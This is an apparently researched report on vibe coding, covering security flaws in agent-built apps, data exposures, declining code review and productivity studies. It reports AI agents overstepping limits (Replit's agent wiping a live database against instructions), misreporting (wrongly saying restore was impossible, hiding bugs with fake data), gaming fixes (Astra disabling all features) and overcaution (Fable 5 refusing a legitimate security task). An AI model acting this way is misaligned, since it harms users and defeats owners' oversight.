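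Ordinary tests are little help here, because they check that a program does what it should without checking that it stops an attacker. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example in which the safe and unsafe versions differ only in the order of two lines, and both pass every ordinary test. Vibe coders by definition skip the code review that could catch the difference. Haynes estimates that an engineer would need half an hour to review each of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions. That would cost about $7,800, while the whole run cost $672.

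SusVibes can't show that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a person had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would all score zero for security. The tasks also differ greatly from personal software, since the average project has 236,000 lines of code.

### The flaws in 200 live apps

The apps that Deng and colleagues audited are closer to what vibe coders make. They collected 9,041 open-source apps built with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had made at least 90% of the saved changes and written at least 90% of the code. They couldn't tell whether anyone had read the code, but half of the projects went from the first change to the last in about eight days or less, which leaves little time for a careful review.

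The researchers then picked 200 live web apps at random. Agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each remaining report by hand. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, with a median of six per affected app, and rated 66% of them high or critical. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do something they shouldn't have had permission for.

The researchers also traced how each flaw arose:

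| Cause | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a necessary precaution | 55% | The app puts text from outside into a page without making it harmless first |
| The design was good enough only for a demonstration | 15% | The app "encrypts" login details in a way that anyone can reverse |
| A protection didn't reach the whole program | 9% | New parts of the program require a key, but 11 older parts don't |
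| A repair weakened a protection | 8% | A second way to log in, with a fixed password, gets around a login error |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 6% | The owner publishes a backup that contains users' details |
| Temporary code stayed in the program | 4% | The login never checks the password |
| The model invented a technical detail | 1% | The program calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
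| The user asked for something unsafe | 1% | The program disguises a secret key by shifting its characters |

The largest group of problems is particularly hard for a beginner to prevent. Someone who doesn't know that an app must store passwords in scrambled form won't ask the agent to do it, and the login will work even if the passwords aren't scrambled.

To find out what helps, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the flaws. They gave each job to an agent three times under each of eight conditions and checked whether the same flaw returned. The baseline was a short request to GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle model at the time. These are seven of the conditions:

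| Condition | How often the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Extra security instructions in the harness | 11.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Replacing Terra with the strongest model made no difference, but adding three words to the prompt more than halved the rate. The detailed request produced the worst results because the agent followed it literally and used less judgment. People who copy technical instructions they don't understand may therefore make their apps less safe.

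In 21% of the runs in which the flaw returned, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the code anyway, often with only a warning or a code comment. A vibe coder won't see the comment. The experiment also tested only for the original flaw in each job, so code written with the safer prompts might have contained other flaws.

Like SusVibes, the audit has no human comparison group. Deng and colleagues do cite data from OWASP, a web security nonprofit, in which only 3.7% of apps had flaws in access permissions. They warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data cover different software and were gathered with different methods. A fair test would run the same audit on human-written apps of similar size and purpose.

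### From Lovable to Moltbook and Grok

The best-known case of missing database rules involved Lovable, the browser app builder. Until at least 15 April 2025, strangers could read or change data in apps made with it because the rules on who could see which rows were too weak, according to the official description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). That description was published on 30 May with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. A researcher had scanned 1,645 of these apps and found 170 with databases open to anyone, according to a later social media post that Intruder quotes.

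Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. This is reasonable for customers who know what a database rule is, but Lovable's product is for people who don't program, and many of them won't know they have accepted it.

The problem was still common in 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports a scan by the Hamburg security company Crissy Field with the newspaper Handelsblatt. The company found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase, the database service Lovable connects to most often. Of these, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without requiring a login.

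Most of those records may be harmless, since a shop has to show its products to everyone. Email addresses are a better sign of trouble, and 7,403 projects (21%) included them. In one case, the open data included more than 80,000 forum profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages.

An open database can also let strangers change the data. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder says he wrote none of the code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its Supabase database. The database held private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords and would have let a stranger post as any agent on the site.

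Some apps expose data because anyone can open them, not because of anything in their code. On 10 November 2026, the security company Claroc reported that 35,578 apps made with Grok's app builder could be opened without signing in. Many were harmless, but *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) lists a hospital's staff roster and a clinical briefing about a patient in intensive care. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) also reports internal material from X and more than 30 other organizations. An app's creator could check for this without reading any code, by opening the link in a browser that isn't signed in.

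The security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and files from several app builders and hosting services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company information, so counting every open app as a leak makes building software without reading the code look worse than it is. Still, a leaked medical file does the same damage however many harmless apps are online.

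### Safer defaults and automatic audits

App builders could prevent many leaks by keeping data private until the owner grants access. RedAccess's chief executive says the apps the company found were public by default. If data is private by default, a forgotten access rule produces an empty page, which the owner will notice, instead of a leak.

A safe default can fail when the owner asks the agent to fix the page, because the quickest repair is to open the data to everyone. Deng and colleagues traced 100 flaws to repairs in which the agent removed an error by weakening a protection. The default therefore works best if the agent can't switch it off without clearly warning the owner.

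Agents can also find flaws much better than their own code would suggest. Deng and colleagues' auditing agents found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice website built with many of them. On the 200 real apps, the agents reported 2,125 separate problems, and the researchers confirmed 56% of them. Claude Code did part of the auditing and had also built many of the apps, so an agent can evidently miss a precaution while building a feature and still recognize the problem when its only job is to look for one.

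The audits were thorough, with four separate searches and about 14 million tokens per app. Results on Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which tests how well models find flaws in application code, are less encouraging. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58 in a run that cost $56. The score combines how many flaws a model found with how many of its reports were correct.

Models are also getting better at repairs. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, gave two models a task that read like a security report. Fable 5 failed it three times, apparently because it mistook the task for something dangerous. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report.

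The easiest precaution for someone who doesn't read code is to ask for a separate security check before putting the app online. Deng and colleagues recommend that it cover logins, permissions, input from visitors, secret keys and unfinished tasks. They advise treating the app as a prototype even after this check. The risk is much smaller for a program that stays on its owner's computer, has no other users and holds no secret keys.

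### Deleted data

Agents can also cause harm before the program is finished. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was more than a week into building an app with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

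The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty database results, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. The more useful explanation is that the agent had access to the finished app's database while developing the app, so a single bad command could destroy real records. Nothing in the system enforced the instruction to stop, which was only text in a conversation.

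Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced changes. Replit began separating the database for development from the one for real use, and it worked on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. Separating the databases is the stronger change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The problem continued after the models of 2025, and OpenAI investigated file deletions by GPT-5.6 in 2026.

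A sandbox such as Codex's limits this kind of damage. But the agent can still damage the project's own files, because it must be able to change them, and it can damage an online database if the user gives it the password. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so asking the user to approve each command isn't a dependable substitute for a sandbox.

Backups protect against mistakes that get past the other defenses, if the agent can't delete them too. An owner who keeps anything valuable in an app therefore needs a copy stored where the agent can't access it, and should try restoring it once before relying on it.

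### Errors that the program hides

A program that crashes at least tells its owner that something is wrong. Coding agents often write code that catches errors and continues, which can turn an obvious failure into a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for a travel budget that converts euros to dollars:

```
try:
    rate = get_exchange_rate()
except:
    rate = 1.0
```

The program gets the exchange rate from a website. If the website is down, the last line sets the rate to 1. A hotel bill of €800 then appears as $800, even if the correct amount is $920. The owner sees a normal page with a believable total. Without the last two lines, the program would stop with an error, and the owner could ask the agent to fix it.

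The nonexistent encryption function in Deng and colleagues' audit caused harm in the same way. Every call to it failed, but the surrounding code caught the error, so the app kept storing its secrets without effective encryption. The researchers note that most invented details break something visible and get corrected during development, which leaves the ones that cause no obvious error.

Made-up data can also hide faults. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Sample data is useful while someone is designing a page, but if it stays in the finished program, a broken connection to the real data may go unnoticed.

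Silent errors are hard to count because the usual methods, such as the on-screen grading in Vibe Code Bench, tend to miss them. It helps to compare the program's results with independent answers, and to tell the agent that the program should stop and show a message, rather than substitute a value, when it can't get the information it needs.

### Code that becomes hard to change

Code can work today and still make the next change risky. This often happens when the same rule is written in several places. If a household app calculates a child's allowance on the main page, in the monthly report and in a reminder, the agent has to find all three when the amount changes. If it misses one, the app will show different amounts in different places.

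The risk of an incorrect update grows with the number of copies of a rule. If a rule appears in 12 places and the agent has an independent 95% chance of updating each one correctly, it will get all 12 right only 54% of the time.

Deng and colleagues traced 110 flaws in real apps to security measures that the agent had applied in some places but not others. In one program, for example, 11 older parts lacked the key check. Another 50 flaws came from temporary code that nobody had gone back to finish. In a team of programmers, a reviewer or a list of open tasks might have caught these.

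In their figures, apps with up to 5,000 lines of code had 2.1 flaws on average, and those with more than 20,000 had 12.4, but the number per 1,000 lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. The higher total matters to an app's users, but the lower density gives no sign that the agent writes worse code as an app grows.

Research on long-term costs is inconclusive. Siddeeq and colleagues found that most comparable sources report higher maintenance costs over time, but called the evidence weak because some report the opposite. Michels and colleagues cite field experiments in which programmers with AI help completed 26% more tasks a week, but also randomized trials in which they worked 19% more slowly. They suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with old code, or slows it down. None of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this, and most of the programmers in such studies read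 the code.

It is also unclear how many of these programs last long enough to need much maintenance. Only about 15% of the 9,041 projects had changes spread over more than 90 days. Some owners probably gave up, others may have finished a small program that needed no more work, and some projects were probably too new to have more than 90 days of changes.

Instead of repairing tangled code, the owner of a small program can have a newer model rebuild it from scratch. That could be cheaper than a long series of repairs, and it removes whatever the old model left behind. The owner needs a description of what the program should do, including the exceptions added along the way, and a copy of the data that the new version can read. Without that description, the unread code may be the only complete record of how the program works.

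## Does the practice work for software other people depend on?

The practice can work when the people who depend on the software lose little if it breaks. The game company Spawn, for example, lets agents change its live game every hour and undoes whatever goes wrong. The evidence is much less encouraging for software that handles money or private data. In a September 2026 test on companies' existing programs, the best model made the requested change correctly in only 39% of attempts. Professionals also seem to be reading less of the code that agents write than they did in 2025.

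### Whose risk is it?

In May 2026 Willison put the usual rule bluntly. If a bug in a personal tool hurts only its maker, "go ahead", but vibe coding software for other people is "grossly irresponsible" because it puts their information at risk. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Unread code may contain serious faults that its maker doesn't know about.
2. People are free to take that risk with their own time and data.
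3. Other users haven't agreed to the risk and usually can't judge it.
4. Anyone who exposes other people to a risk should take reasonable care to reduce it.
5. With software, reasonable care means that someone who understands the code has read it.

There is good evidence that unread code has hidden faults. Deng and colleagues, for example, found security flaws in 91% of the apps they audited. It is harder to separate software that affects only its maker from software that affects other people. Paterson made his fasting timer for himself, but his doctor reads its figures, and a private address book contains other people's addresses. Some users also accept the risk, such as friends who play a game knowing that nobody has read its code. Who could get hurt and how badly matters more than the number of users, which is only a rough guide to the possible harm.

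The most disputed claim is that reasonable care requires reading the code. Human reviewers miss faults too. If tests, a separate security check and a quick way to undo mistakes protected users as well as a reviewer does, a maker could take reasonable care without reading the code. Some projects that many people depend on aren't willing to rely on those safeguards alone. According to Michels and colleagues, the Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions, and the Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes.

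### Willison's unread production code

Willison admits in the same essay that he no longer reviews every line agents write for his production software, which other people use. For example, he doesn't read the code for a routine piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results in a standard format. He is sure that Claude Code will get this right and can add tests and documentation. But he feels guilty and wonders whether releasing code he hasn't reviewed is responsible.

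Willison defends not reading the code by comparing the agent to another team at a large company. If that team offers a service for resizing images, he reads the documentation, resizes some images and starts building on the service. He looks at the team's code only if something goes wrong.

Willison also sees the main objection to this comparison, which is that a team has a reputation to protect and has to answer for bad work, while Claude Code doesn't. The engineer who releases the code is still accountable to its users. But somebody on the image team has probably read the service's code, so Willison doesn't have to, whereas nobody has read his own agent's code if he skips it.

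Willison also worries about what he calls "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time a model writes correct code unsupervised, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. Even a long run of successes on only simple changes is weak evidence of how the agent will do on an unusual job.

Buyers can partly rely on other users' experience. Willison says a large company choosing a customer database should want at least two other giant companies to have used it successfully for six months. This works without anyone reading the code, but the first companies to try the product have no such record.

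### How professionals used agents in 2025

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All of the developers had at least three years of professional experience.

Nine of the 13 developers, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two of them refused to let the agent install certain packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

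In the survey, developers reported changing the agent's code about half the time on average. Sixty-seven of the 99 said qualities such as correctness and readability mattered to them when they used agents.

The title claims more than such a small sample can support. The researchers found almost all of the 13 participants through their own networks, and people may work more carefully when someone is watching. Only 6% of the people invited to take the survey responded. The study also ended just before the release of the November 2025 models, which led many programmers to trust agents with more of their work.

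### Less human review in 2026

The best evidence that review has declined comes from a single company, which makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 of the company's pull requests, submitted by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

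Output per developer had doubled by April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. People were reviewing more pull requests than before, yet the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Given the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many pull requests had not been reviewed by another person.

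The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and the rate of follow-up fixes stayed flat. This suggests that the company could cut human review without an obvious loss of quality. But it made three times as many changes, so it had to undo about three times as many. Companies also undo changes only after somebody notices a problem, so these figures could miss undetected security flaws.

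Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 into public projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. No human reviewer appeared on GitHub for 44.3% of them. The share was two thirds for Claude Code and one in eight for Cursor. Some developers may have read the code before submitting it, which GitHub wouldn't record. But half of Codex's pull requests were merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time for a careful review after submission.

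### Spawn: hourly releases and fast rollback

Spawn is an online game that players change by talking to Savi, an agent inside the game. Willison tried it on his phone and asked for a castle and then a dragon, which he rode around the castle. According to Spawn's *Games Made with Words*, the game launched in February 2026 and the team has fewer than ten people.

In October 2026, Willison quoted Spawn's founder, Jacob Sansbury, describing how agents running on Claude Fable develop the game autonomously. The tokens cost more than $3 million a month, which Sansbury says is 30 times the company's payroll.

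The agents edit the live program and release changes every hour. About 60% of their work starts with an error in the running game, a bug report from Savi, something odd in the logs or a request for a new feature. When a player runs into a bug, Savi reports it to another agent, which decides whether to fix it, leave it alone or treat it as a question of game design. The player usually gets a change within an hour, with a message in the same chat.

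Spawn treats an hour without a release as the most serious kind of emergency. Sansbury argues that when releases are less frequent, unreleased changes pile up and known problems last longer. Agents can also keep only a few hours of work in view, so he thinks frequent releases help them stay coherent.

StrongDM puts most of its effort into checks before release, but Spawn relies heavily on fast rollback. In 30 seconds, it can restore the earlier version of whatever broke without affecting the rest of the game. When an alarm goes off, an agent takes charge of the problem. Spawn also breaks things on purpose to test its recovery methods.

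The choice of model matters a lot. Sansbury says that Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 made this way of working possible, and that Opus 5.5 isn't quite good enough. When the company asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working because Astra had disabled every feature and marked it to be turned back on after the fixes. A disabled feature can't leak anything, so a test that checked only for the reported flaws might well have passed.

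Willison has trouble imagining this style of development for software with higher stakes, but he thinks it seems to work surprisingly well for a game. If a dragon disappears, the player notices at once, loses a few minutes of fun and soon gets the dragon back. Rollback works less well for other kinds of faults, because it restores the program without reversing what the program did in the meantime:

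| Fault | When someone is likely to notice | What remains after rollback |
|---|---|---|
| A game feature stops working | Within minutes | Some lost playing time |
| Invoices leave out sales tax | Perhaps months later | Wrong invoices and unpaid tax |
| Strangers can read private messages | Possibly never | Copies of the messages |

If nobody notices a fault for three months, it hardly matters whether undoing it takes 30 seconds or a day. This applies to Spawn too, since a leak of players' chats with Savi would be hard to notice and impossible to reverse.

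### Changing a company's existing program

Most software that people depend on already exists, so an agent has to change it without breaking what works. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests this on programs that the company licensed from other businesses, including an events app with more than 200,000 users. The code is private, so models can't have learned the answers from the internet.

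In one task, a billing system is sending every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate it from the buyer's address, and others don't collect tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem but still issue the invoice. Once the customer has paid, the program has to report the sale to the tax service under the invoice's number. The agent gets these rules in one paragraph and has to work out the rest from the code and the connected services.

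Eight models attempted ten tasks eight times each, which makes 80 attempts per model. These are six of the results:

| Model and harness | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31 of 80 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 27 of 80 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 25 of 80 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 23 of 80 | 28.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 15 of 80 | 18.8% |
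| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 13 of 80 | 16.2% |

Ten tasks are too few for a reliable ranking. Fable 5.1's standard error would be about 5 percentage points if all 80 attempts were independent, but about 15 if it always passed some tasks and always failed the others. The real figure is in between, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The slightly older Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a different software engineering test, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Even so, a success rate of 39% is far too low to release a billing change without checking it.

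### Would a project's maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers are the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each one.

METR also accounted for disagreement among human reviewers. It included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

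They rejected some changes for poor style or needlessly long code, which makes a program harder to maintain but may not affect its users. Other changes broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. These would have reached users if the project had relied on tests alone.

The study somewhat disadvantages the agents by giving them only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so late-2026 models would probably do better.

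### Does AI help less with old code?

Michels and colleagues try to reconcile two trial results, a 26% gain and a 19% slowdown, by suggesting that the gains from AI shrink or even reverse on old code. If they are right, AI helps least with many of the programs that people depend on most.

The evidence for the gain comes from a randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gain. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

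METR measured the slowdown in an early 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%.

Besides the age of the code, these trials also differ in the developers' experience and how the researchers measured productivity. The choice of tasks may have mattered too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting large, open-ended new projects, which AI might have helped with more.

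The customer-support company provides a better comparison, because its developers worked on both old and new code. After they started using AI, they produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This supports the idea that the gains shrink on old code, but not that they reverse. As He and colleagues note, the newer code also uses more modern technology, which could explain part of the difference. The developers also chose when to start using AI, and more pull requests may not mean more useful work.

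METR started another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new participants took 4% less. Michels and colleagues would predict a larger speedup for the new participants, because their projects included newer and less mature code. But both confidence intervals include zero, so the result is very weak evidence against that prediction.

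METR considers the new results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has five jobs. Four take two hours each with or without AI, and the fifth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Using AI for everything cuts the total from 28 hours to 10. If the developer keeps the fifth job out of the trial, AI will appear to save no time. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

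People's own estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated the benefit in earlier studies. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research, but a typical study uses only five. They concluded that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

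The amount of code is an even less reliable measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal poll in which the typical research employee estimated a fourfold increase in output. Kwa (2026) calculates from the code figures that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' total output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

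## Who builds software this way, and does it take programming skill?

Millions of people use coding agents and app builders, but nobody has counted how many of them leave the code unread. Programming knowledge seems to help even when the code is hidden, although it explained only about 15% of the differences between participants in the best controlled study. People with no programming background have built working programs, but nobody knows how many others tried and failed.

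### Users of agents and app builders

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the agent had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were "knowledge workers", and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. But they mainly use Codex for things like reports and spreadsheets, so the 20% doesn't measure how many nonprogrammers build software.

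OpenAI's labels can't provide that count either. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's own usage data, used a model to sort Codex users by what they asked for. Anyone whose requests were mostly about software was labeled a developer, so a nurse who used Codex only to build an app would be labeled one too. The study also shows that agents were still unusual among the general public. Of the people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal plan over four weeks in mid-2026, fewer than 1% used Codex, compared with 17.3% on company plans.

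Anthropic doesn't publish a total for Claude Code. In February 2026 it said only that weekly users had doubled since 1 January, Amplifying notes.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) collects app builder companies' own claims about usage. Replit reports more than 40 million users and Lovable more than 10 million projects. These numbers aren't comparable, since one person can start many Lovable projects, and a Replit user may have signed up once and never returned. Replit's chief executive also wrote in 2025 that 75% of its customers never write a line of code. That comes closer to measuring vibe coding than most figures do, but customers who never write code may still read it.

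### Commits on GitHub

The often repeated claim that Claude Code writes 4% of public commits on GitHub comes from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), which the research company SemiAnalysis published on 5 February. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. The free part of the article shows a chart but doesn't explain the method. Anthropic has also cited the figure, but took it from SemiAnalysis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

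A separate count gives a similar result. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) puts Claude Code's share at 0.7% in the last week of September 2025 and 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026, with all AI tools together at about 5%. The 4% figure was therefore plausible for early February, but it is now ten months old. SemiAnalysis predicted more than 20% by the end of 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a later count to check this against.

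Such counts normally include only commits that carry an agent's mark, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Between the two weeks that AI Focus compared, weekly public commits rose by about 30 million, and Claude Code accounted for only 2.4 million of that increase. Either something else caused most of the growth or a lot of agent-written code has no mark.

Estimates also depend on which projects are counted. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the AI share of commits in the projects it followed rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Its data for December to April contained 886,122 commits by Claude Code, while AI Focus counted 2.6 million in a single week.

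Counting projects instead of commits gives much higher figures, because a project is included if it has even one trace of an agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had such traces by 21 February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous" in newly created projects.

AI tools increase commits more than they increase finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised commits by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

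### New apps in the App Store

The usual App Store figures are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that The New York Times reported (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). About 600,000 new apps came out in 2025, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the number a year earlier. Downloads grew by just 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

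At its developer conference in June, Apple said developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour, as Burkhardt (2026) reports in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*. At that rate, Apple would receive about 4.3 million submissions in half a year, nearly eight times Sensor Tower's estimate of new releases. The difference probably consists of rejected apps, repeat submissions and perhaps updates.

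Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Many of the new apps may have hardly any users. A failed commercial product and an app that one family uses every day would look the same in these statistics, and most personal software never reaches an app store.

### The 63% figure and other surveys

Articles about vibe coding often say that 63% of its users aren't developers. fmerian's *The State of Vibe Coding 2025*, a post on the website Product Hunt, attributes the number to a report by the team behind v0, Vercel's app builder. Vercel benefits when people who don't program try v0, and its announcement, Hermann and Messick's *What you need to know about vibe coding*, promotes vibe coding. It is unclear whom Vercel counted or how it decided who was a developer. The figure might describe v0's customers, but it shouldn't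 be applied to everyone who builds software with AI.

Other surveys have similar problems. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* covers 1,000 US adults, but the app builder Base44 sponsored it. *You don't have to be a developer to benefit from vibe coding* (Tudino, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the automation company Zapier, but that survey included only employees who had already built or deployed something, so it can't show what share of people have tried. IIM Bangalore (2025) surveyed 868 people in various professions, but did so before the November 2025 models came out.

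None of these sources directly measures how much code goes unread. A commit may show that an agent wrote something, but not whether the user read it. The GitHub totals can include Willison's carefully reviewed work, and they miss household apps that never leave their owners' laptops. To measure vibe coding in the strict sense, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of users how much of the code they read, or watch them work.

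### An experiment with hidden code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested whether programming knowledge matters when people can't see the code. They recruited 100 students in Zürich, about half of them in engineering or technology. Each student used an app builder made for the study, with a chat window on one side and the running app on the other. The builder used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and showed the code only as a blur while the model wrote it.

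In each of three timed tasks, the students explored a sample app and then had to reproduce it or add a feature. Two tasks used ordinary apps, one for planning meals and one for scheduling exams and courses. The third used an app with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't infer its purpose. Students had to describe the apps themselves, because they could have pasted a written specification into the chat. One of the researchers then graded each feature without knowing whose app it was.

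The students also took a computer science test, wrote a short essay explaining a technical idea to nonexperts, and solved reasoning puzzles. The table shows how strongly each result was correlated with the average score on the three apps:

| Measure | Correlation with app score | After accounting for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science knowledge | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing skill | 0.29 | 0.19 (could be chance) |
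| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |

These effects are modest. The average app score was 45 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 19. A student one standard deviation above average in computer science knowledge would be expected to score about 7 points higher (0.39 × 19), and a student equally far above average in writing 5 to 6 points higher. Computer science knowledge and writing together explained 21% of the variation in scores.

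Nobody could read the code, so the students who knew more computer science must have had some other advantage. They may have been better at breaking a problem into parts or may have known more precise words for what they wanted. Experience with chatbots doesn't explain it, because students who used language models more often did slightly worse. Clearer prompts went with better apps (a correlation of 0.48). Earlier research by Lucchetti and colleagues, which Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite, suggests that beginners mostly need to put more information in the prompt, because rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped.

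Every student had already taken an introductory computer science course and used a language model for programming. The experiment therefore compares people who know some computer science with people who know more, and the gap between programmers and complete beginners could be larger. The experiment also can't show whether taking a course would make someone better at vibe coding. Several students ran out of time when they were close to a working app, so speed mattered more than it would at home.

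### Studies of beginners

Research on people who have never programmed consists mostly of small studies and personal accounts. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary education with no experience in software development. She wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio build an app from it, tested the app and got its mistakes corrected. The specification, the model's replies and the finished app were in Romanian, so she didn't need English either. But she was already good with computers and AI tools, and she is an author of the study.

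*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports "early promise", with important caveats, among clinicians with little or no coding experience who built health apps. Its authors are clinicians who adopted the method early, so they may be more enthusiastic than most.

The "novices" in a study may not be new to programming. *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026) compared eight novices with eight experts, but the novices were new only to D3, a library for making charts. All 16 participants had used vibe coding tools before, and all were graduate students or had graduate degrees.

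### Have newer models weakened the link?

Nobody seems to have repeated the Zürich experiment with a newer model, and the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, doesn't list such a comparison among its main findings. A better model would probably narrow the differences on those three tasks, since scores can't differ if everyone builds a perfect app. People might then attempt harder programs, where knowledge could matter again.

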